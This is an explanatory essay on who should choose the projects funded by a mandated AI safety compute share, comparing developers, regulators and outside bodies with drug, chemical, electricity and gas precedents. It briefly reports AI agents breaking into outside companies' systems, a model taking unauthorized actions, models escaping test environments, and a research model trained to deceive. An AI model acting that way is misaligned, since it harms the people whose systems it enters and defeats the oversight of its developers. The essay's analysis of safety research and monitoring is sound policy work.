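# Who should direct the research under a mandated AI safety share

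## What a mandated safety share is and what directing it means

A mandated AI safety share is a rule requiring AI developers to devote a minimum fraction of their resources to safety research. The resource can be money, staff or compute (time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models). Developers here are companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Safety research includes getting models to pursue the goals their makers intend, understanding how they work internally, and testing them for dangerous abilities before release.

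Proposals for such a share respond to an imbalance between safety research and AI development. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were on safety, while investment in training the leading models was tripling every year. A minimum share would increase the amount of safety research, but a developer could fill any quota with work that is useful mainly to itself, or to hardly anyone. So a rule about how much to spend also raises the question of who chooses the research.

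### Three versions of the share

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI voluntarily pledged 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more. If a company's compute doubled every six months, the pledged amount would be 2.5 percent of its total after eighteen months. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the Superalignment team never received the compute.

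Three months after OpenAI's announcement, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal reported the figure when the preprint appeared, a week before an international summit on AI safety, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The share is measured in money and comes with a rough list of nine research problems, from interpretability (working out what a model is doing internally) to resilience against attacks that use AI.

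The most detailed version is in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The proposal would require a developer to spend at least 70 percent of its compute running models for outside customers and at least 25 percent on transparent safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. "Transparent" means that the developer publishes the results and, by default, the code. The developer could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

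The group offered 70 and 25 as examples and described all its proposals as tentative, the result of most of a week's work. It would start with a safety floor of around 5 percent, low enough that nobody would need to worry if the developer effectively spent it all on capabilities. It would raise the floor once the arrangement seemed to work. For now, it recommends pilots at 5 to 20 percent.

The three percentages have different bases, so ranking them by size is misleading. For example, a developer with 1,000 units of compute might use 550 for research of every kind and 450 for serving customers. If its research budget were all compute, a third of that budget would be about 183 units, which is less than the 250 units in a quarter of its total compute.

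### What the law requires now

No law now in force appears to impose a safety share. Laws and codes for frontier developers mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of frontier models to publish transparency reports about their safety testing, and the largest must also write detailed safety frameworks, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this "a light-touch approach" in its analysis before the bill passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules, found whistleblower protection in most of them and incident reporting in many, including SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and New York's RAISE Act (not yet in force). A developer could meet duties like these with a safety team of any size.

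There is even less at the federal level. In early August, the law firm Steptoe's selective tracker of AI legislation (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images posted without consent. Several broader drafts are in circulation. The main sections on frontier developers in one of them, the Great American AI Act, cover transparency, incident reports and outside audits, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Another, from the AI developer Anthropic, would require testing, published safety plans, incident reports and regular review by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Neither summary mentions a minimum for research. The economist Li Gan (2026) noted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 sets aside no compute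 for safety research.

KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) describes a pending bill, the Frontier AI Safety Act, from Democratic state senator Josh Becker. Under the bill, major developers would dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and undergo independent verification. KALW does not give the percentage or say who would choose the research.

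### Five decisions and four candidates

Directing a safety share means deciding what the reserved resources go to. This involves five decisions that can be made separately, as one project illustrates. One experiment OpenAI planned for its new team was to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its techniques would catch them.

Someone first has to set the agenda, which includes deciding whether the share should go to hidden misalignment at all, ahead of, say, defence against cyberattacks. Next, someone selects projects, choosing this experiment over several others on the same theme. Someone then allocates people and compute. The experiment may get 40 units, strong engineers and the company's newest model, or it may get 5 units and a model from two years ago. After some months, someone has to decide whether to stop. If the techniques keep missing the misaligned models, the project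 could be a dead end or could have found something important. Finally, someone decides whether to publish, which in this case may reveal that the company's own safeguards do not work.

If a body controls only the research agenda and the selection of projects, someone else can undo its choices by denying a project resources, ending it early or withholding its results.

The three versions of the share divide these decisions unevenly. Bengio and colleagues supplied an agenda but did not say who should choose projects within it. OpenAI kept all of the decisions inside the company. Two of its senior researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, were to lead the team, and the company expected to revise its research priorities and planned to share the results broadly. The AI Futures Project would take most of the decision about publishing away from the developer and let outside auditors rule on exceptions.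 The developer would keep the other four decisions unless it gave its compute away.

Four kinds of body could do the directing:

- The developer itself, whose staff would choose the projects in much the way they choose any others.
- A regulator, meaning the public agency that enforces the share and could also say what it is for.
- An independent panel, a standing body of scientists whom neither the developer nor the regulator employs.
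- An external grantmaker, such as a foundation or a public research funder, which awards money or compute to researchers outside the developers and does not regulate anyone.

Several of the proposals also include auditors, who have access to a developer's systems and check how it used the reserved resources. Auditors are not candidates in this sense, because their job does not require a view on whether the research was worth doing.

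### A thousand units under the 70/25 floors

Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of compute and the full floors apply. It must use 700 units to serve outside customers and 250 for transparent safety research, and it may use the last 50 to make its models more capable. Whoever directs the 250 units directs five-sixths of the company's research compute. In a pilot, the safety share would be between 50 and 200 units.

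The 250 units could go to either of two directors: one who wants the company's next product to be safer, or one who wants knowledge that every developer could use. The amounts below are invented, but the projects are of familiar kinds.

| For a safer next product | Units | For knowledge useful to every developer | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and closing ways to misuse the coming model | 100 | Methods for reading the internals of many different models | 90 |
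| Monitors that watch the model in service | 70 | Training misaligned models on purpose to test detection methods | 70 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | 50 | Ways to predict dangerous capabilities before training | 50 |
| Repairing faults in how training rewards this model | 30 | Repeating earlier experiments on models of other sizes and designs | 40 |

Both directors comply with the floor. An auditor might query a line or two but would have little reason to fail either list.

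The first director has a decent argument. Harm comes from particular models that people use, and a good general theory of models does not fix a fault in the one about to be released. The work also pays off within a product cycle, so the company has every reason to do it well. But the company might have done much of it anyway, in which case the share has changed how the spending is recorded more than what research gets done. The second director's projects are slower, and they would benefit rivals who paid nothing as much as the company that funded them, so a company left to itself would probably fund too little of that work. Some of it addresses gaps that affect every developer. For example, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out.

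A couple of the items are hard to classify. The AI Futures Project lists better monitoring of running models among the possible uses of safety compute. But running a monitor every day looks more like operations than research, and a director could choose to use much of the 250 units for it.

Repairing the training rewards raises a different problem, because the repaired model may also be better at its job. This is a capability spillover, a gain in a model's capabilities from safety work. The AI Futures Project assumed in its projections that the 25 percent for safety would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5 percent to them directly. For the developer with 1,000 units, that is equivalent to another 50 units, which doubles its official capability budget. No one has measured the real figure, which would depend a good deal on which projects the director picked.

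### What Gan's model assumes about the director

Gan's model estimates how much safety compute might reduce the risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It covers one developer during an 18-month takeoff, from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the developer gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and the model puts the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent.

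In Gan's model, a regulator can move compute from customers to safety as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the period. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent lowers the probability to 58 percent. The probability falls further, to 51 percent, if the developer starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and tapers to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Front-loading works better because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. Customers also give up less, because early on there is less compute to lose and the models are weaker.

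Gan states that the drop from 75 to 51 percent is the output of an assumed scenario, not an estimate. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. With a starting point of 25 percent, the same kind of policy leaves 14 percent. Gan also assumed how effective safety research is, setting it so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75 percent to 40, and acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive.

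Safety knowledge accumulates in the model by a short formula. Each month the stock of knowledge, S, grows by

σ × y(s), where y(s) = ½ + ½ √(s / 5%).

Here s is the share of compute in safety research and σ is the productivity of that research, which Gan sets at about 0.086 a month. The stock multiplies every later hazard by e<sup>−S</sup>, so a month of work at the usual 5 percent share cuts all later hazards by about 8 percent. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since the developer gets it in ways such as studying the models it has already deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

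This formula doesn't depend on who picks the projects. Gan's developer follows the rule and has no private objective, and a unit of safety compute yields the same knowledge whichever of the two lists above it goes to. Only σ reflects how good the research is.

Later hazard depends heavily on σ. If the safety share is held at 25 percent for a year, later hazard falls, on Gan's numbers, to 19 percent of what it would be with no safety knowledge. If the director chooses projects half as productive as Gan assumes, while the learning that needs no compute carries on as before, the figure is 33 percent. If the projects yield no safety knowledge, it is 60 percent. Gan did not run this comparison, but it follows from the formula.

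A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), assumes the regulator must commit to a rule before learning how productive safety research is. One of the rules is a pair of compute floors, with 25 percent for safety. Across ten versions of the safety technology, the floors lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. If safety research achieves nothing, they raise it by 5.4 points, because the slowed developer spends longer operating each dangerous model and gets no protection in return. In that case, a floor that draws only on customers' compute would leave the risk unchanged.

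In the companion paper, productivity is a fact about the field, set by a random draw, that no one in the model can alter. Some of it probably is fixed in this way, but some must depend on whether the people spending the compute choose good problems. The choice among the four candidates could change that second part.

Gan's work treats spillover the same way. The first paper tested rules that the regulator fixes in advance, without knowing which of 13 versions of the safety technology is true. Where safety work does not advance capability, the chosen rule came within 0.15 points of the best choice made knowing the true version, at the 11.5 percent budget. Where safety work does advance capability, the shortfall reached 5.9 points in the main case. The developer in the model cannot influence the amount of spillover, whereas a real director could favor or avoid projects that produce a lot of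 it.

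## The case for letting the developer choose

Developers have an obvious claim to pick the projects, because their staff know the models better than anyone outside does and they control the computers on which much of the research has to run. A legislature that let them choose would be delegating in the economist's sense, leaving the decision to someone who knows more but whose aims differ somewhat from the public's. The case for delegating is that the developers' knowledge improves the choice of projects more than the difference in aims harms it, especially if the law can easily narrow that difference.

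### What only the developer has

Vox's 2023 *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an experiment that would be hard to run outside a developer. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working on a version of the company's model Claude with a public goal of answering helpfully and a private goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether the usual training on human ratings would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, warned him that training might destroy a crude version of the deception simply because it is inefficient.

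Hubinger needed the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because he had to retrain it. Outsiders can run similar experiments on models whose weights are public, but they have to guess whether the results hold for newer models, which is even harder when those models are secret. In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A panel that chose projects from the published literature would not have known what those faults were or which to study first.

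Developers also already have a system for choosing research projects. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute and has had to rank about 300 internal projects, according to the podcast listing for Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). A regulator or a new panel would have to build a similar system from scratch.

Developers can also redirect research quickly. On 7 August 2026, internal tests left OpenAI unable to rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's own framework. In July, agents running on other OpenAI models had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Less than two weeks after the Astra tests, OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. It kept its largest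 planned run on hold and used smaller runs to test its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, paused some cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Neither company was acting on a regulator's order. These were mostly operational decisions, but research sometimes has to change direction just as fast, because a new failure may be the best thing to study next, and a committee that awards grants twice a year would respond too late.

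The last advantage is confidentiality. A careful study of how a model escapes from its test environment is also a partial set of instructions for escaping. The details can stay with people who already have access to the model if the developer chooses the project, but an outside body's members and reviewers would have to see at least some of them to make that choice.

Confidentiality is the weakest of these arguments in practice, because it also lets developers hide embarrassing findings. The Australian government has said that OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of Chen's interview with MIT Technology Review. OpenAI confirmed another intrusion, into a German-language wiki, only after Reuters had reported it, according to The Indian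 Express's *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*. Some findings need to stay private, but a developer that decides alone which ones will be tempted to withhold those that make it look bad.

Developers may also have a reason to choose research that helps their rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company publishes safety techniques and other companies adopt them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes his evidence from hiring. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

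The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects some candidates cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters. He also thinks the "top" Anthropic is racing toward is still far too low. The mechanism is also limited as a way to direct a safety share, because it rewards what job candidates can see and admire. That would cover a famous line of research better than, say, repeating old experiments on models of other sizes.

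### How publication would discipline the choice

The AI Futures Project would let developers keep choosing and rely on publication to keep them honest. It credits Hubinger with inspiring the idea.

The rule addresses an enforcement problem. If the law simply required 25 percent of compute to go to safety research, someone would have to examine each project and decide whether it was really about safety. The group thinks a regulator would find this very difficult, because the company knows much more about the work and most research mixes safety and capabilities. So its auditors would mainly check whether the company published the work, which is easier.

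Publication is supposed to discourage the company from using its safety compute for capability research. Normally a company that finds a better way to train models keeps it secret and gains on its rivals. If it makes the same discovery on transparent safety compute, it pays for the compute and its rivals get the method for free. It would therefore do better to run capability research on the compute the law leaves for that purpose. Publication also lets anyone notice a flagrant violation, such as a paper on faster training filed under safety.

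The details matter because a company could try to publish as little as possible:

- The company could withhold code without asking only under exceptions agreed in advance. The group's example is code that would reveal a model's architecture.
- Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more, case by case. The auditors would have full access to the records of what was run, and instructions to make sure that any capability progress came out.
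- The floor would rise from its starting level of about 5 percent only after adjustments to the rule had produced safety progress without too much capability progress.

The last step requires someone to measure progress in both capabilities and safety. For capabilities, the group suggests a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The group offers no similar index for safety, so a regulator would know much more about whether the mandated research was advancing capabilities than about whether it was improving safety.

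The argument about bearing the whole cost works best if the company is free not to spend the compute. Under a mandatory floor, it has to spend the compute on something and publish the result, whichever project it picks. The cost is then the same for every project, so the company cares about how much of each project's benefit it can keep after publication. The table shows this with invented values for three projects that each use 10 units of compute.

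| Project | Value to the company if secret | Portion it keeps after publication | Value after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training method that makes models more capable | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| A repair for a fault in its own next model | 12 | 75% | 9 |
| A detection method that works on any developer's models | 6 | 50% | 3 |

The publication rule leads the company to choose the repair instead of the training method, so it achieves its main purpose of removing the incentive to spend the safety budget on capability work. But the company still ranks the detection method, which would help every developer, last or tied for last, because publication gives it no reason to prefer knowledge that others can use.

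The case in the first row could also go wrong. A company with far more compute than its rivals might publish a training method that only it has enough compute to use, and keep most of the benefit. Companies that the floor does not bind, including those in China, can also read published work, which is one reason the group would limit the requirement to safety research if the United States acted alone.

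The AI Futures Project itself worries that researchers may avoid production code, the software that the company uses to train and run its actual models. If a company has to publish everything used in an experiment, it won't want to include its best algorithms. Its safety researchers would then work with older or simplified systems, and their results might not apply to the company's actual models. This would weaken the case for letting the developer choose, since access to the real systems was the main reason to do so. Allowing more redactions would let researchers use the real systems, but each redaction also makes it easier to hide capability work.

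The group is unsure where to strike the balance and considers one alternative competitive, in which the company would not have to publish. Auditors would verify that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The floor would depend on the size of that gain. Researchers could use production code freely, but the auditors would have to make the fine judgments that the publication rule was designed to avoid.

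### Paying the developer instead

In 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a voluntary arrangement. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* would give companies a 25 percent tax credit for qualifying research. A company would have to increase its spending from the previous year, publish its findings, subject to security redactions, and keep a public policy on how it manages risk as its models grow more capable. The Treasury and the tax authority would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years unless renewed.

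The two-page proposal does not make clear whether the credit covers all of a company's qualifying spending or only the increase. If it covers all spending, a company that spent $100 million last year and spends $120 million this year gets $30 million, so it makes money by adding $20 million of research. If it covers only the increase, the company gets $5 million, and the extra research still costs it $15 million. On either reading, a company that spends a steady $120 million every year gets nothing after the first year, even if the research is excellent.

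ARI would let the company choose its topics almost freely. The eight qualifying areas run from alignment and interpretability to data privacy, bias and "human-AI collaboration", and the last could include much ordinary product design. The credit pays the same rate for all eight, so it gives a company no reason to move from the repair in the table above to the detection method. Its advantage over a floor is that nobody has to set a percentage, but a company can decline the money.

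### The Superalignment team

ARI cites OpenAI's Superalignment team as an example of what commercial pressure does to safety research. The team is also the best-documented test of the case for letting the developer choose, since OpenAI identified the problem, decided how much to commit and chose the team without outside interference.

In the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) found that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent it had been promised over four years. According to one of his sources, it could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of computing power, the team's first-year budget would have been 200 units on the first reading, 50 on the second and as few as 10 on the third. On the third reading, nobody could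 have shown that the company was breaking its promise until the final year, and the team lasted less than a year.

Instead of the promised share, the team got compute through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could apply for "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely rejected the team's applications. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others involved in the decisions included Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Neither McGrew nor Murati replied to Kahn's requests for comment.

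The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. One source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, and five thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. The sources said Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence inside the company to argue successfully for its share. He and his co-leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25.

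All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had a side in the dispute they described. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, did reply to Leike. They thanked him, wrote that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model, and called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn read their approach as putting much more weight on testing models then in development than on theoretical ways to make more powerful future models safe.

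A legal floor would have prevented part of this, because it would have defined the 20 percent and an auditor would have noticed when the compute failed to arrive. But the reply from Altman and Brockman suggests that OpenAI's leaders might have used a mandatory share to test the next product. That is a defensible research judgment and would satisfy most definitions of safety, but the Superalignment team might still not have received the compute.

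The episode also complicates the argument from knowledge, because the people who know most about a risk often do not control the developer's compute. Months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI employees warned executives, including Brockman, that the company was not monitoring its models properly during training, according to a New York Times report that Newsroom America relays. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, also criticized the company when he left in 2026. He called its approach reactive, meaning that it fixes problems only after they emerge, Tom's Hardware reported in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

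A mandate could deal with this by giving the head of the safety team control of the reserved compute and barring other executives from taking it back. Neither the AI Futures Project nor ARI proposes that. Such a rule would still leave the choice inside the company and would keep more of the knowledge that justifies leaving it there.

### The reallocations of late 2026

OpenAI had changed its position considerably by autumn 2026. Chen said the company had moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, and that it now monitored all training runs. For a company with 1,000 units of compute, that would be 50 to 100 units, within the range the AI Futures Project suggests for a pilot.

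It is unclear how much of it is research. OpenAI said its new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it), The Next Web reported. The company did not say how much of its compute it monitors. If it monitored 250 units out of 1,000, monitoring would use 50 units, the whole shift at the low end of Chen's range. If it monitored 500, monitoring would use 100 units, enough to take up the shift at the high end too. Monitoring may well be the most urgent use of the compute after a summer in which agents escaped, but a law meant to increase research would have to specify whether monitoring counts.

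In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

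Only a developer could have made this move, since no grantmaker could have assigned a hundred people who already knew how Anthropic's models were built. The move's size as a safety share is hard to judge, though, because a headcount doesn't measure compute and some of the work is ordinary computer security. For instance, the company reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those fixes protect the models from thieves, but they may not teach anyone much about whether the models are safe.

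Both companies can also reverse their measures. Amodei presents Anthropic's as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic went public less than two weeks before the essay, raising $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its new shareholders may be less patient with a long series of delays than with one of six weeks. Chen said OpenAI would not take itself far off the frontier.

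Leaders at both companies now want binding rules, and the rules they describe would leave the research to developers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to The Indian Express, he called for "mandated safety bars" that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, and wanted increasingly automated research to focus on the unsolved problems. Amodei would let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

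If rules stop a company from training or releasing its next model until that model is safe enough, useless safety research will delay the company, so it has a strong reason to choose its research well. This is a better argument for letting the developer choose than relying on its goodwill, and it means nobody outside the company needs to judge its projects. The argument depends on regulators being able to tell whether a model is safe enough, which is one of the things the research is supposed to find out. Such rules also favor work on the next model over work on later ones. The AI Futures Project thinks its own proposal for a legal limit on risk may have this problem and not give companies enough reason to do long-run safety research.

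### Brazil's electricity companies

Brazil has mandated a research share since 2000, when it passed Law 9,991. The law requires most electricity companies to devote 1 percent of their net operating revenue to research or, for distributors, to research and energy efficiency together. Under a later amendment, the companies direct only 40 percent of the research money, through projects they run under the rules of ANEEL, the electricity regulator. Another 40 percent goes to a national science fund and 20 percent to the energy ministry. A generator with net revenue of 1 billion reais would owe 10 million and choose the projects for 4 million.

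Until 2008, companies needed ANEEL's approval before starting a project. The regulator then moved its main evaluation to the end, when it judges whether the project was original, applicable and relevant, and whether its costs were reasonable. If ANEEL rejects the spending, the company has to return the money to its research account and spend it again. The company can start quickly and choose its own projects, but it bears the risk of choosing badly. This is close to what a developer would want from an AI safety share, though the risk of having to pay twice would probably give companies a reason to prefer conventional, low-risk projects.

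The evaluation also does not show whether companies would have paid for the same projects without the law, which is what matters for a safety share. A project can be original and reasonably priced either way. And electricity distributors are regional monopolies, so they lose much less by sharing what they learn than an AI developer would.

ANEEL has also chosen some research topics itself. In what it calls strategic calls, the regulator names a subject of national importance and invites companies to propose projects on it. It issued one on solar power in 2011, another on energy storage in 2016 and a third on electric vehicles in 2018. The companies still design and run the projects. ANEEL presumably issued the calls because it doubted that enough companies would have chosen these subjects on their own.

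## The case for letting a regulator choose

In its strategic calls, ANEEL named only a subject and left most of the work to the companies. With an AI safety share, a regulator could go further and order particular studies, or approve each developer's research plan before the developer uses the compute. The main argument for giving a regulator that power is that it can consider benefits that a single company has no reason to consider.

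In the hypothetical publication example, the repair was worth 9 to the company after publication and the detection method was worth 3. Suppose the company has four rivals, and each would gain 1 from the repair, which mostly concerns the company's own model, and 5 from the detection method. The repair is then worth 13 in total and the detection method 23. The company would pick the repair, but a regulator that adds up everyone's gains would pick the detection method.

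A regulator can also compare the plans and unreleased models of companies that can't see each other's work. Five developers might each spend 50 units building nearly the same test for dangerous biological knowledge. A regulator with all five plans could have one company build the test and free 200 units for other work. It could also have a second company deliberately repeat the work, since some repetition is worth paying for. If the same fault turned up in three companies' unreleased models, the regulator would be the first to suspect a training method they all use.

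Putting research on bioweapons ahead of research on loss of control is partly a judgment about which risks the public should bear, but company executives answer to shareholders. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate a large shift of resources across companies, agencies and markets.

### Two ways to direct research from a public agency

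Regulators in other industries have directed research in two ways. One is to order a particular study and make the company pay for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for drugs already on sale, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does it for chemicals under section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The other is to approve a whole research program. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) did this each year for the Gas Research Institute, a nonprofit that the US gas industry founded in 1976, and let pipelines charge their customers for the program.

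| | Drug studies | Chemical tests | Gas research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framed the question | FDA | EPA, often on the advice of a committee of federal agencies | The institute, in a rolling five-year plan |
| Designed the study | The company, with FDA review | EPA, which specified the test methods | The institute and its contractors |
| Ran it | The company or its contractors | Laboratories hired by the manufacturers | Outside laboratories, universities and companies |
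| Paid | The company | The manufacturers, who could share the cost | Gas customers, through a surcharge |
| Enforced completion | FDA | EPA | The institute, with FERC reviewing the program every year |

### Drug studies after approval

In 2007, Congress gave the FDA a general power to order safety studies of drugs already on the market. Before that, the agency relied mostly on promises that companies made when they won approval. In 2006 it reported that companies had not started 65 percent of the 1,231 drug studies then open, though some were not yet due. Congress had also recently watched Merck withdraw Vioxx, a widely used painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks. Under the 2007 law, the FDA can order a study when it has reason to suspect a serious risk. It must first conclude that side-effect reports and its own surveillance can't answer the question, and it can order a clinical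 trial only if a less demanding study would not be enough.

In 2011 the FDA required makers of asthma inhalers to run trials that no company would have chosen to run. Earlier evidence had linked one class of drugs, long-acting beta agonists, to rare deaths, but it was unclear whether the risk remained when patients also took an inhaled steroid. Finding out would take a trial with thousands of patients. The company that ran it would be hurt by a bad result, and its competitors would benefit from a good result almost as much as it would. The required trials included four in adults and adolescents, with 11,700 patients planned for each. The designs were similar enough for analysts to pool the results. The trials found no significant increase in serious asthma events, and in December 2017 the FDA removed its strongest warning from inhalers that combine the two drugs.

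An AI regulator could have every developer train a misaligned model using the same recipe and test the same detection methods on it. Researchers could then tell whether a method works in general or only on one company's models.

Many of the FDA's other studies have gone less well. In a 2017 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Woloshin and colleagues followed 614 studies that the FDA had required, or that companies had agreed to do, in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, 54 percent were complete and 20 percent had not started.

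The FDA loses most of its leverage once a drug is on sale. In 2011 the agency approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company confirm its benefit in a further trial. American women had little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug, so the company recruited heavily abroad. The results came in 2019 and showed no benefit, but Makena stayed on the market until 2023. Fines for not completing a safety study add little leverage, because the law caps them at $10 million for all the violations in a single proceeding, or 1 percent of a year's sales for a drug that earns $1 billion.

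In 2022, Congress changed the rules for drugs like Makena, which the FDA approves early on limited evidence. The agency can now require the confirming trial to be under way before approval. An AI regulator would do well to copy this, because a developer has a strong reason to start a study if a model's release depends on it, and much less reason once customers are using the model. The regulator would need some control over release to impose such a requirement.

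### Chemical test rules

The chemicals law sensibly avoids duplicate testing by letting one company test a substance while the others that make it contribute to the cost. Getting tests ordered in the first place was harder.

The EPA originally had to write a formal regulation for each set of tests. To do so, it had to show that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people might come into contact with it. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate. So it often needed evidence of a danger before it could order the tests that would reveal it. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. EPA officials said that a regulation could take two to ten years to finish.

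Those delays would be too long for AI. The takeoff in Gan's model lasts 18 months, so even the fastest of these rules would have arrived after it ended.

In 2016 Congress let the EPA require testing by order instead of by regulation. It also dropped the requirement to show a possible risk first when the agency needs the data for a risk evaluation. These changes removed much of the delay, though companies can still sue. In March 2022 the EPA ordered manufacturers to test how the industrial solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane affects bird reproduction. A federal appeals court threw out the order in July 2024 because the agency had not adequately justified it.

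So how slowly a regulator acts depends partly on how legislators write the law. An AI statute could let a regulator order a study in a few weeks and require the developer to begin while it appeals. A bad order would then harm the developer, perhaps considerably if it had to give 100 units of compute to a pointless experiment. A cap on how much of the safety share the regulator can commit by order would limit this harm.

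### The Gas Research Institute

FERC could oversee the Gas Research Institute's research without picking individual experiments. The institute consulted its industry members and outside advisers, then submitted a plan. FERC's staff reviewed the plan, other parties could object, and the commission decided whether the work had a reasonable chance of benefiting gas customers within a reasonable time. Once the commission approved the budget, the institute's member pipelines added a surcharge of at most a cent or two per thousand cubic feet of gas. At its peak, the surcharge raised around $200 million a year.

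The arrangement paid for work that individual gas companies had little reason to fund. The best-known example is coalbed methane, gas trapped in coal seams. The US produced almost none of it in the early 1980s, when the institute was starting to study how to extract it. By 2000 it made up about 7 percent of the country's gas production. The institute was only partly responsible, since the Energy Department also funded research and Congress gave producers a generous tax credit. But any company with the right land could use what the institute learned about how gas moves through coal.

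Nobody tracked a completion rate comparable to the one for drug studies. FERC approved a portfolio, and a good portfolio includes some projects that should be stopped. The yearly review also handled outdated topics reasonably well, because the institute could drop a subject from its next plan without a change in the law.

Competition ended the surcharge. In the 1980s and early 1990s FERC opened the pipelines to rival sellers of gas, and large customers began to shop around. A pipeline that collected the surcharge was at a disadvantage to one that didn't, and some industrial customers had long objected to paying for research that mainly helped others. In 1998 FERC approved a settlement that phased the charge out by the end of 2004. The institute merged with another gas research body in 2000.

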